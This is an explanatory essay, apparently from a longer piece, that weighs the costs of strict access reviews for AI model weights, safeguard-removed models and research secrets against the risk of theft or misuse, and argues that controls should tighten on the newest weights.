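In an invented example, a careful review takes 2 hours of waiting and 15 minutes of an approver's time. If 30 people each need the model's weights twice a week for 48 weeks, the reviews take 6,480 hours a year, or about $1.3 million at $200 an hour. For a model worth $1 billion, the reviews are worth the cost if they lower the yearly chance of theft by at least 0.13 percentage points. Applying the same review to 2,000 people who each need an unreleased model once a week would cost $43 million a year. If misuse of that model would do $200 million of damage before the company cut off access, the reviews would have to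 lower the yearly chance of misuse by 22 percentage points, which is hardly plausible. These figures overstate the burden because people can do other work while they wait.

The case for strict review of access to weights fails if the review drives people to workarounds. One borrowed checkpoint in a team folder, as in the invented case, puts the file back within reach of the people the rule was meant to exclude, and the company gains nothing from the delays. Strict review works only when technical barriers keep the files in guarded storage and people with urgent needs have an official route that is faster than asking a friend.

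| Asset | Is a slow, strict control worth it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including recent checkpoints | Yes, with an emergency route | Few people need the files, and the company cannot recall a stolen copy |
| Models with safeguards removed | Yes, for open-ended use | Few people need them, and some of the possible harm is irreversible |
| Unreleased models with safeguards | Rarely; quick approval and good logs are better | Many people need them, and the company can cut off access |
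| Research secrets | Only for a handful of ideas | No system can stop a conversation |
| Ordinary tools and files | No | The delays use up patience that the weights need |

A few research ideas may warrant strict compartmentalization because a rival could use them immediately, provided a small team can do all the work on them. For other ideas, compartmentalization would keep researchers from using solutions their colleagues have already found, and many would still discuss their work at lunch.

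The value of strict controls also changes over time. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects models to improve faster than defences mature, which is a reason to put the strictest controls on the newest weights. The same commentator thinks that openly available models such as GLM 5.3 already match the restricted Mythos 5. Once anyone can download an equivalent, a strict control on an older model mostly protects its owner's investment. The company could then relax that control and ask employees to tolerate strict controls on the next model instead.
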